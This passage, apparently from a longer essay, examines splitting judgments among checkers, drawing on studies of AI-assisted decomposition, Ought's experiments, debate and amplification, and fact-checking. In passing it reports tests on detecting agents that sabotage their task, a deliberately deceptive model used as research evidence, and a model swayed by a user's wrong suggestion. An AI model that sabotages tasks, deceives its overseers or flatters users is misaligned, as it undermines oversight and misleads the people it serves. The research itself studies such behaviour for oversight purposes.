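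The total failure on deception didn't recur. On 106 transcripts of agents that might be sabotaging their task, individual people were right 56.0% of the time alone and 68.6% with the split. Gemini alone was right 71.7% of the time. The earlier gain on fact search didn't recur either: the majority answer was right on 80.4% of the 240 test questions when people worked alone, and on 76.7% with the split. (The model had no access to web search while it was helping people, which can't have improved matters.)

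People's accuracy across all questions rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. It rose by 11.5 percentage points on the questions that Gemini got right when it answered alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong. Per 1,000 questions, that is roughly 70 more correct answers where Gemini was right and 50 fewer where it was wrong.

The split produced 20 more correct answers per 1,000 questions, a small gain if people are there simply to answer questions. But it made them worse at catching the model's mistakes. They would have corrected about 132 of Gemini's errors per 1,000 questions without the split, and they corrected about 80 with it. In one test, which asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan, people gave the right answer on detailed unsafe plans 89.7% of the time alone and 84.9% of the time with the split.

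The filled-in answers probably explain much of this. On questions about different cultures, the model had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and in most sessions the person had nothing left to fill in. People were reviewing the model's work, and it is easy to agree with a list of plausible answers. Xu and colleagues had found no such shift towards the model's errors, but they give conflicting accounts of whether people in their experiment saw the model's answers to the subtasks, so it is hard to know how much to infer from the difference.

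The choice of pieces can steer people as well. One question was which of two replies to a worried screenwriter was better. All three people who worked alone chose reply A, as did the person who had received the replies. The model had split the question into subtasks, including which reply validated the writer's concern in a more empathetic and detailed way and which was better overall, and had filled in B for both. All three people who saw this split chose B. They took between one and six minutes, while those who worked alone took at most 80 seconds, so they don't seem to have been careless. One subtask could have counted against B because it showed that the replies shared most of their text, but the final answer didn't take this into account. The example isn't conclusive, since the people judging saw only part of the conversation and there may be no wrong choice between two such replies.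 Still, asking which reply is more validating assumes that validation is what makes a reply good.

In another case, the question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer and 60 years after a certain Danish producer, neither of whom it named. Gemini found the director, Nicolas Winding Refn, when it answered alone. When it helped people, it showed them only the subtasks, some with answers filled in. Three people each relied on a different filled-in answer for the producer, and each reached a different wrong director. The birth dates only make sense together, so a mistake in the first look-up made everything after it wrong, even though the question looks like a series of separate look-ups.

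Shi and colleagues collected the answers with and without the split in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference could come from the people. Both teams recruited lay people online. An expert would probably have done better on the chemistry and might have objected to a bad split, but it is less clear whether experts would also resist a confident, filled-in answer. Both teams also used small or fast models. A stronger model might choose better pieces, but it would also write more convincing answers to them.

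### When to stop splitting

Ought's ten-minute limit gives a practical rule for when to stop dividing a task, but time is a poor guide for judgments. A person can quickly decide whether a proposal is bold and be wrong, and spending hours on the question might not help.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) raises this problem for a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Combining that research into an overall assessment is a fuzzy task, and splitting it up gives pieces such as "How relevant is this experiment to whether the new system will deceive us?" The experiment might have used a small model that its designers deliberately made deceptive. Experts disagree about how much can be learned from that about a large model that nobody made deceptive, and if the answer is wrong, every assessment that relies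 on the experiment may be wrong too.

Existing methods such as debate and amplification assume that a person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect some pieces to remain fuzzy however the task is split. In their view splitting is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the original task, and they leave open how often this holds in alignment research. (Even then, combining the answers is a problem of its own when the pieces of evidence are correlated.)

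When there are many pieces, it isn't enough for each to be easier to judge than the whole. Suppose a person judging the whole is right 70% of the time, and a checker judging any one of nine pieces is right 95% of the time. If the checkers' errors are independent and any one error makes the verdict wrong, the verdict is right only 63% of the time. Each checker would have to be right 96% of the time to match the person judging the whole. With three pieces at 95%, all the answers are right 86% of the time. In real arguments the verdict is often less sensitive to single errors, but the calculation is a reason to prefer a few substantial pieces to many small ones.

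It is also hard to tell whether a piece is easier to judge. Checkers who agree seem to understand the question in the same way, but they can all be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves but doesn't exist. Comparing the checkers' answers with known answers settles the matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for an expert to judge and hard for anyone else, so that the expert's answer shows whether the split helped the non-experts.

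A funder who wants to know whether a proposal is bold might split the question into whether the method is new and whether anyone has asked the research question before. A checker can look up whether the research question has been asked, but judging whether the method is new still takes taste, because almost every method resembles an older one in some respect. Asking whether each part of the method is new would probably make the judgment worse, since the boldest idea in a proposal may be to combine familiar parts. Each further split also removes some of the context the checker needs. It is better to stop there and give the question about the method, along with the whole proposal, to someone who knows the field.

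### Are good splits scarce?

The researchers in these experiments treat bad splits as fixable with better instructions. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is much more pessimistic. In 2022 he argued that people are generally bad at dividing up intellectual problems, that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people has seen this, and that proposals such as amplification amount to an infinite bureaucracy. He called this a rant and warned that it was deliberately one-sided, but his argument is serious.

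Wentworth's favourite cases involve two people who each have part of the knowledge a task requires. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. In his experience, the contract they write together will usually be worse than one written by a business owner who also knows the law. The same goes for a designer and a programmer. For centuries, companies have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but no general solution exists. He concludes that good ways of dividing a problem, and people who can coordinate the parts, are scarce.

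He also points to an Ought experiment in which people worked on programming problems in relay, each for a few minutes, passing their notes to the next person. One participant said that people mostly repeated each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone.

The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that companies are a misleading comparison. Economists attribute most of the waste inside and between firms to people wanting different things. An employee exaggerates their own contribution, for instance, and a supplier hides the real cost. If everyone is a copy of the same well-meaning person, as in some versions of amplification, that source of waste should disappear. Wentworth replied that the start-ups he had worked at, with about twenty people who broadly shared a goal, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Even when nobody lies, people struggle to work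 out whose contribution made the difference and how much a request will burden somebody else.

Another participant supported him with a story about a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating which risks were acceptable. They saved most of that effort by putting a price on risk and letting everyone decide for themselves. Dai accepted that finding out other people's costs takes work, but argued that work is exactly what amplification has in abundance, at least in theory. He wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited free labour would still not be enough. (He was sceptical of the proposal himself, for this and other reasons.)

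Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that using copies of one AI model makes it worthwhile to develop much more sophisticated ways of dividing work. A company has to teach an elaborate procedure to every member of staff who will follow it, whereas with copies of a model the effort is roughly fixed however many copies there are. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if the whole approach depends on it, people should already be testing such procedures. Before the relay experiment, Shah had also predicted that ten minutes per person would be far too short for a hard problem, though he would have been considerably more optimistic about thirty.

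Others pointed out that large companies, with different departments doing different parts of the work, build things no individual could. Wentworth didn't deny this, and he named production lines and competitive markets as examples of good division. But a hundred people can get more done than one simply by working a hundred times as many hours. Factored cognition makes the stronger claim that they can do it without anyone doing a large part of the thinking. An engineer in the same discussion said that ten people on his teams could design a better device than one, but only because they kept explaining things to each other until each understood most of the project. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, which no one who knew only about lasers would have found. He thought that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time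 would have been a disaster.

Much of this dispute depends on how general splitting has to be. Someone who wants to use it for all of alignment research needs a good split for every problem, and Wentworth is right that a single problem without one could be fatal. A funder or a city council only needs a good split for one kind of decision, and it can also keep people who understand the whole, which amplification tries to do without. In Wentworth's example, the two people have to write a contract. Checking an existing contract is easier to divide, because the lawyer can look for clauses that won't hold up in court while the owner makes sure that the delivery dates are realistic. Nobody in the discussion offered much evidence about checking, and the experiments by Xu and Shi and their colleagues were also mostly about producing answers, even where the answer was a verdict on somebody else's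 work.

Copies are also less useful for finding missing pieces than for coordinating, because if one copy doesn't think of the tunnel, the others probably won't either. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet in which questions they got right, but only 0.41 between people and models. They measured wrong answers, not omissions, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that when a model has written the list of pieces, a person should write the second list.

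## Giving each checker enough context

Cutting a piece from its surroundings can change what it means, so checkers can get even well-chosen pieces wrong. Wu and colleagues found an example when they had a model summarise novels passage by passage. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model called it a marriage proposal.

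Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 summaries of the earlier passages along with each new one, as many as would fit in its input. Using the earlier text itself worked less well, because so little of it fitted. But whoever writes a summary has to guess what a later reader will need. In a detective novel, a detail in chapter two may matter only in chapter twenty, when it is no longer in the summaries. A main theme of a book, such as resentment between two characters, can build up through small remarks that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

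The people who judged these summaries had a similar handicap. Wu and colleagues told them to compare each summary only with the text the model had received, which in later steps consisted of other summaries. Someone judging a later step would therefore have accepted the marriage proposal as fact. Whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than the individual steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors adding up.

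### Putting the context back

Researchers who look for factual errors in AI-written text often split it into atomic claims, each with one piece of information, and check each claim against a source. Many then add a step called *decontextualisation*, which *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes as rephrasing a claim so that people can fully understand it without the original document. This step works against the splitting because it puts back some of the information that splitting removed.

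*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives an example of how adding context can make a true claim false. Splitting a sentence about one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema produces the claim "He was a director", which nobody can check without knowing who he is. Restoring the context turns it into a claim that Quentin Tarantino was an influential director in the 1930s. Tarantino is a director, so the original claim was true, but the new one is false because he was born in 1963.

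Wanner and colleagues tested several methods on the same set of AI-written biographies. The checking model found 33% of the claims supported when it saw only the bare claims, and 46% when they restored each claim's context. Other ways of supplying context gave figures from 42% to 62%. A higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, but since the biographies didn't change, much of the score depended on the context the checker received. Wanner and colleagues recommend giving the checker the bare claim to verify and the version with context as background.

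Dates and conditions are also easy to lose. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Without the exclusion, a checker could find a figure that includes those departments and wrongly reject the claim. But if the date and the exclusion stay in a single claim with the number, a wrong year makes the whole claim false even when the number is right. *TriQua* keeps the core claim and attaches each condition as a labelled part, so the checker can mark which part is wrong.

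This worked better than most of the other splitting methods they tried, but not better than leaving the claim whole. On short claims that came with the relevant evidence, checking the whole claim got an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.2 with their main model, against 85.9 for their method. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6 and 83.5. Splitting made the checks too strict, because one doubtful part was enough to reject a claim. When the claim and its evidence fit on one page, there is little reason to split the claim. Liu and colleagues suggest that splitting may help more when the checker has to search for the evidence.

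In *The Warrant Gap* (2026), Dey and Collomosse had small open models split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Having the model then compare the evidence with the full claim again brought accuracy back up to 78.7%. In the ten comparisons where splitting did harm, this step recovered about half of the loss on average. Human checkers can take the same precaution with little extra work, as long as someone reads the original claim at the end and not just the list of answers.

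The extra step of comparing the evidence with the full claim doesn't help with what Dey and Collomosse call an *undercutter*, where a piece of evidence supports the claim on its own but something in its surroundings defeats it, unless someone passes on those surroundings too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covers that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. Whoever writes a briefing therefore has to test whether it works.

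### Forty-nine arguments about film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports the most direct test of whether people can check an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a claim tree, with quotes from the review as evidence. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked out quotes to rebut each step.

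The judges weren't shown the review. Some saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated the probability that it was true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step passed.

Ought compared three versions of each argument. At depth 0 the judges saw only the main claim, at depth 1 they also saw quotes, and at depth 2 the argument included subclaims and each judge saw one step. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 argument trees, 24 with a true main claim and 25 with a false one. More than half of the judgments were about the 207 steps at depth 2. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

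| Version | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: claim only | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Depth 1: claim and quotes | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotes | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The perfect precision at depth 0 rests on two accepted claims. At depth 2, the procedure accepted ten true claims and one false one, and rejected 14 true claims and 24 false ones. An accepted claim was very probably true, but a rejection was much weaker evidence that a claim was false. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate.

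These results depend heavily on how Ought pooled the judgments. It had to choose which judgment should represent a step, for example the median or the lowest, and how high that judgment had to be for the step to pass. It made both choices after seeing the data, separately for each depth, so as to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. Other choices at depth 2 gave much worse results:

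| Judgment that represents a step | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| A quarter of the way up from the lowest | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| The median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The best setting at depth 2 also used roughly the lowest judgment of each step, and passed the step if that judgment was above 23%. An average argument received about 32 judgments, and a single very sceptical one could make it fail. This probably worked because the judges were too trusting. Their average was above 50% on most steps, even for claims that the experts considered false, so the most doubtful judge was often the most informative. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. The precision of 91% would probably be lower on new arguments, because there were so few arguments and the settings were chosen afterwards.

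Ought doesn't claim that depth 2 beat depth 1. Some judges at depth 2 could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, so even a real difference might have come from the extra text.

### What the judges could not see

To find out why verdicts were wrong, Ought examined mistakes made under the second setting in the table above, listing nine false claims that the procedure accepted and 12 true ones that it rejected. In eight of the nine acceptances, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. A step was too complicated in eight of the nine as well, and most of the arguments had both problems.

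One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but none connected the excitement to the political statement. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point out the missing connection, because rebuttals had to be quotes and no quote could show that it was missing.

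In other cases the judges reasoned well about misleading quotes. If *S* is a false claim, *q* a quote and *t* the full text of the review, Ought describes the pattern as

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

This means that someone who has read only the quote should think the claim more likely true than not, while someone who has read the whole review should be confident that it is false. For example, one argument claimed that a film was about high-school activists, and quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks in the review suggest this, including that one of the activists is a college graduate. They were hard to condense into a short quote, since a rebuttal could have only 200 characters and a review might have 5,000.

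Better judges would not have solved this problem. Someone who gives the claim a probability of 60% after reading the quote has made no mistake, and pooling the answers of a hundred such people would still give about 60%. The only remedy is to also show the judges whatever in *t* cancels the quote's effect, and somebody has to read *t* to find it.

Context can also provide evidence that no single quote contains. In one paragraph, a reviewer describes a film about Ruth, one of the decent people who silently put up with the hostility of others until they snap. She meets an old racist at the nursing home where she works. In a traffic jam, she watches a man rev his pickup truck until it belches black smoke. Later, in a bar, a stranger who had seemed nice gives away a plot twist in her new book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, though no single sentence in it gives much indication of whether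 the film is good.

Ought expected larger trees to handle such paragraphs, but even in a larger tree, one judge would have to see all the sentences to decide what they convey together. It would be simpler to give one judge the whole paragraph, which is about 750 characters long. A text should stay in one piece when its effect is spread over several sentences.

Lost context doesn't account for every mistake. In eight of the 12 wrong rejections, the people who built the argument contributed to the error, for example by choosing a claim whose truth was unclear. Ought also warns that its employees wrote the claims and the arguments, knew what the experiment was for, and chose claims that suited a two-level tree. The results may not apply to claims that require longer chains of reasoning.

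In an earlier version of the experiment, Ought let judges ask questions. Each judge could read at most 650 characters and had to choose between answers from two experts, one of whom was trying to deceive the judge. Every question a judge asked produced two more answers, and a new judge had to choose between those in the same way. One tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after two months the top-level question still had no answer.

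Ought ended its experiments on factored evaluation in late 2019, before it had shown that deeper claim trees give better verdicts. It then built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and later became an AI assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Ought kept the idea of small checkable steps by designing the assistant around supervising the steps of its reasoning instead of the results.

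### When less context helps

More context isn't always better, because it can include things that shouldn't influence the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested an early Claude model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model either reasoned step by step as usual, wrote and answered subquestions in one continuous text, or answered each subquestion in isolation. In the isolated version, one copy of the model had to work out how big a Great Dane is without knowing that the original question was about kangaroos. In a second test, the user said which answer they thought was correct, and it was always a wrong one.

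| How the model answered | Accuracy | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 64.7% |
| Subquestions in one continuous text | 85.6% | 56.5% |
| Subquestions in isolation | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Using subquestions barely lowered accuracy when the model could see everything at once. Isolating the subquestions lowered it by about four percentage points, perhaps partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the context. But isolation also hid the user's opinion from the model while it answered the subquestions, and when that opinion was wrong, the isolated version did best. Its accuracy still fell by nine points, because the model saw the opinion when it split the question and when it combined the answers.

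The experiment used a model that is now old and questions with known answers, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. Knowing which answer somebody wants also influences people. The person checking the tram's cost needs to know about the tunnel, but not that the mayor has already promised the tram to voters.

### Writing a briefing

A briefing for the person checking the tram's cost should state the exact question, including whether the cost covers vehicles as well as track and which year's prices to use. It should include the passenger forecast, because the cost depends on it, and the strongest opposing evidence, in this case the survey that found the need for a tunnel. Someone with no stake in the tram, rather than the planner, should select that evidence by reading the whole file and looking for anything that would change the answer.

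A short description of the background may not give a checker enough context. *RCMN* (2026) tested how well AI models understand misleading public messages when given only the claim and a brief account of its context. The models could often work out how readers would take a message and what its author intended, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when it did so by leaving something out.

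Checkers should also be able to reply that they can't tell. The claim-splitting procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) returns "Cannot be decontextualized" when a sentence can't be made to stand on its own. Ought's film judges had to give a probability no matter what they were shown. If they had been able to say that a quote was too short to judge, someone could have sent them the rest of the paragraph.

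A funder can test a briefing by giving it to three people, giving the whole file to three others, and asking all six the same question. This directly compares the two probabilities in Ought's formula. If the briefing readers mostly say that the city can afford the tram and the file readers mostly say it can't, the briefing has left out something important. The test takes a lot of people's time, so it makes most sense for pieces that could decide the verdict on their own, or for a briefing format that the funder will use many times.

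### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought's film experiment limited what people could read, while its relay experiment, the one Wentworth cited against factored cognition, limited their time. As Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*, a programmer spent ten minutes on a mathematical problem, then handed over the code and a shared document with notes to someone who had not seen the problem. That person also had ten minutes, and the relay continued until somebody found the answer.

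Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers attempted 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours, and solved four. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, but the time varied widely between problems, and only 25 problems had more than five players.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but one line of code recorded the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the failure. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly long program, which is hard to do in ten minutes. Players could learn from the notes what earlier players had done, but not where an unnoticed mistake was.

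One player described opening a ten-page document with a record of everything people had tried and no clear next step. Sometimes reading it took the whole ten-minute turn. The player got furthest when an earlier person had left a job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players also began marking which notes others could skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document.

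Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than working alone on problems of this kind. They did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone, and most players tried only a few problems, which gave them little chance to develop good ways of dividing the work. Goldhaber later added that the choice of problems, the teams or the software could also explain the poor results. The relay is also harder for participants than a claim tree, because its players worked one after another on the same growing document, while checkers of separate claims don't have to read each other's notes.

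Vaniver (2019), a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected more generally that big thoughts seem to require big contexts. Someone designing a car may start with each part separately, but then changes the parts as they learn what the others require. If the task is split among several people, those working on the engine and the brakes may have to communicate through whoever split it instead of directly. Writing everything down for the next person also takes time, and for some problems there may be too much to write down. Vaniver regarded this as a question for experiments.

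### What briefings cost

Suppose one person needs 10 hours to learn a case and 2 hours to judge it. If the judgment is split among twenty checkers who spend six minutes each, the checking still takes 2 hours in total. The split saves the 10 hours of learning only if the checkers need no background. If each checker first needs an hour's briefing, the total is 22 hours, compared with 12 for one person.

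If *n* checks each take *c* hours after a briefing of *b* hours, they take *n*(*b* + *c*) hours in total. Twenty checks of six minutes each, with half-hour briefings, take 12 hours, the same as the single judge. Splitting a piece further increases the total, because each half takes less time to check but often needs nearly the same briefing.

Giving related pieces to the same person can reduce the time needed. If five people each take four pieces, and a one-hour briefing covers all four, the total falls to 7 hours. They will also notice more connections between the pieces, though a mistake in one briefing can now affect four answers.

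Somebody also has to write the briefings. If that person doesn't know the case, they need 10 hours to learn it. With the 2 hours of checks, the total is 12 hours, not counting the time to write and read the briefings. So in this example, splitting can save working hours only if somebody already knows the case or if the same briefing serves many decisions.

Splitting a judgment can make sense even when it takes more hours in total. Twenty people working at the same time can finish in 66 minutes, including the hour's briefing, while a single judge needs 12 hours, or a day and a half. There may be no one with 12 hours to spare, or the case may need both an engineer and an accountant. An independent check of each piece may also be worth 10 extra hours if the decision commits the city for thirty years.

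The book summaries are consistent with this arithmetic, even though splitting up the books made human feedback over fifty times faster to collect. Wu and colleagues report that reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours, and writing a summary took another hour. Reading a single passage at the bottom of the tree took about two and a half minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another minute and a half. But each book had about 200 such passages, so reading them all and comparing their summaries would have taken over 13 hours, about as long as reading and summarising the whole book.

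Wu and colleagues saved time by judging only a sample of the steps. This works for training, because a model can apply feedback on one passage to others. It is less suitable for a single decision, where an unchecked piece may be the one that matters. They also had people compare three summaries of the same passage in one sitting, so that one reading of the passage served three comparisons. People who worked through consecutive passages saved time too, because they already knew the story so far.

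### Checkers that can read everything

GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so Wu and colleagues had to split up a 100,000-word novel. Many current models can take in about 100,000 words at once, so an AI checker can often have the whole file along with its piece. Giving the file to twenty AI checkers uses computing time rather than twenty hours of somebody's reading. Such checkers often don't need a short briefing, which might leave out the tunnel.

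*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, reports that models become less accurate as their input grows, even when it fits in the context window. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes one remedy, in which the text stays outside the model, and the model selects parts to examine and starts further model calls on them. According to the handbook, the small model GPT-5-mini with this method beat the larger GPT-5 without it on difficult tests with long texts. Unlike the fixed procedure that cut up the novels, this method lets the model go back for another passage when it needs one.

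*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any problem a computer can solve can be divided recursively into subtasks, each solved in a fresh context that passes back only its result. The context each subtask needs can be exponentially smaller than the context needed to solve the whole problem at once. But the proof doesn't limit the number of subtasks, which can be enormous. It also concerns computations, where the information one step must pass to the next is exactly defined. In a funding decision, a large part of the difficulty is working out what the next person needs to know.

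People still read at the same speed. If an AI checker reports that the city can afford the tram and quotes three passages in support, a person can confirm in a few minutes that the passages exist and mean what the checker says, but needs 10 hours to confirm that nothing else in the file overrides them. A second AI system can search for passages that do, which will often help, but the person then has to trust that search instead of the first checker's.

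A council that decides many similar cases can measure how far to trust the AI briefings. It could pick one in every ten cases at random and have someone judge it from the whole file, without seeing the briefings. If human checks take 2 hours for each of the ten cases and the full reading takes 12, the total is 32 hours, compared with 120 for reading every file. One case is weak evidence, but after a few years the council would have a fair idea of how often the briefings leave out something that changes the verdict.

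## How true pieces can add up to a false conclusion

Suppose a funder has chosen the right pieces, every checker was well briefed, and every answer is correct. Someone still has to combine the answers into a verdict, and they can get that wrong.

One checker confirms that a new drug lowers blood pressure, and another confirms that high blood pressure causes strokes. Both claims can be true even if the drug doesn't reduce the number of strokes, because it might also make blood clot more easily and so cause as many strokes as it prevents. Neither checker made a mistake, but nobody asked them whether the two claims together show that the drug reduces strokes.

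Dey and Collomosse borrow the term *warrant* from argumentation theory, where evidence has to justify a claim and not merely accompany it. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give an example of two facts with no warrant between them: because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants. Both facts are true but the "because" is false, and splitting the sentence into separate facts removes it.

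### The same events in a different order

A text can suggest a false cause without using a word like "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a storyteller puts the outing with John first, every event in the story still happened, but Mike's violence looks like a reaction to the outing and Amy seems partly to blame.

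Zheng and colleagues tested whether automatic checkers detect this, starting from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, listed the events in each summary. A program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a fluent new summary in which the events happened in the shuffled order. Two people read 200 of the new summaries and found that almost all changed the meaning but kept the events intact.

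The checkers then scored true and false summaries against the original text. The table shows how often a checker scores a true summary higher than a false one, so 50% is no better than chance.

| What the checker looked at | True summary scored higher |
|---|---|
| One fact at a time | 50% |
| One sentence at a time (best of three methods) | 57% |
| The whole summary | 64% |
| One fact at a time, then the order of events | 65% |

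A better model would not have improved the result of checking one fact at a time, because even a perfect checker would find every fact true in both versions and give both the same score.

Reading the whole summary helped the models, but less when the shuffle was slight. GPT-4o-mini scored 69% when most pairs of events had changed places and 59% when only about a tenth had. Zheng and colleagues tested only small models from 2024 and 2025, and a current model would probably do much better on whole summaries.

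The last method in the table, which Zheng and colleagues designed, compares the order of events in the summary with their order in the original. In effect, it adds the order as another piece. Ten events form 45 pairs, but only the nine consecutive pairs need checking, because if each event came before the next, the whole sequence is right. Checking causes has no such shortcut, because the order of events doesn't determine which caused which.

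A strategic judgment can also depend on the order of events. Suppose an analyst has three confirmed reports: the neighbouring state moved troops to the border, the analyst's own government called up reservists, and the neighbour's minister gave an angry speech. The neighbour may be preparing an attack if its troops moved first, but it may be afraid of one if the reservists were called up first. Three people who each confirm one report without its date can't tell these situations apart.

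### Two people in one biography

True facts can also mislead when they are about different things but are presented as if they were about one. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, and asked language models to write a biography for each name using passages from Wikipedia. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Those dates belong to two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970. A checker who looks up each date finds a page that supports it, so the biography gets a perfect score even though it mixes up two people.

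Chiang and Lee had people check 100 biographies from each of three models in two ways. They first accepted a fact if the page of anyone with that name supported it. They then grouped the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person and checked each group against one person's page.

| Model | Facts that any page supports | Facts that the right person's page supports |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
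| Llama | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The second check reversed the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which made its individual facts accurate. Tulu copied less faithfully but was better at not mixing up different people. These models are old, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current models. But anyone who chose between the two by checking facts separately would have chosen the one that misled readers more.

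Grouping the facts fixes the problem, but it requires reading the entire paragraph. Chiang and Lee found that GPT-3.5 could count the people in a biography about as well as human annotators. Their automatic version of the second check was still too lenient, giving Llama 86.4% instead of 78.4%.

Whoever writes up the results can also introduce errors in good faith. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a model combined claims that had passed a check into biographies. If every step had worked perfectly, all the facts in the biographies would have been true, but in two sets only 94.4% and 92.7% were. Merging accounted for five of a sample of 20 texts with errors. Such merging errors are therefore fairly rare, but readers of the final report see only the merged text.

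Reporting the share of true pieces can also hide a false conclusion. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) presents a collection of real-world claims that people split and labelled by hand. 8% of the subclaims were false, compared with 20% of the full claims. One false subclaim can make the whole claim false, so reporting that 92% of the subclaims are not false may reassure readers more than it should.

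One remedy is to ask another checker whether the conclusion would follow if all the pieces were true. Ought did this in its film experiment, and the judges still tended to overlook missing evidence. It may work better to ask for the missing premise. In the drug example, that would be "The drug has no other effect that causes strokes," which someone could then check like any other piece.

### When majorities conflict

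So far, each piece has had one correct answer. Combining votes causes a different problem when several people check the same pieces and disagree. Suppose a funder will pay for a follow-up to a study only if the study's method is sound and its result matters. Three checkers judge whether the study meets each condition.

| Checker | The method is sound | The result matters | Fund the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
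| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the two conditions for funding passes two to one, so the funder should pay. But only Chloe accepts both conditions, so a direct vote on funding fails two to one. The majority results are inconsistent, even though each checker's own votes are consistent.

Legal scholars first noticed this in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges can split on these two questions as Ana, Ben and Chloe do. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem is much more general, and called it the *discursive dilemma*.

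In one published example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different condition, so all three reject the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the group votes on the conditions separately, it adopts a plan that every member opposes.

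The dilemma can also develop over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well oppose that. A funder who has claims checked over several months can end up with similarly inconsistent answers.

Splitting the work among different people hides any conflict between the majority views on the pieces and the majority view on the conclusion. If one panel judges the method and another judges the importance of the result, nobody votes on the whole question, and the funder sees two clear majorities. The funder can check for this conflict by having a few people judge both pieces and the conclusion.

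### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting isn't the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit consider a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate claims *P* and *Q*, the combined claim "*P* and *Q*", and its negation. They ask whether any rule for turning the members' judgments into group judgments can meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible pattern of opinions, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and logically consistent.
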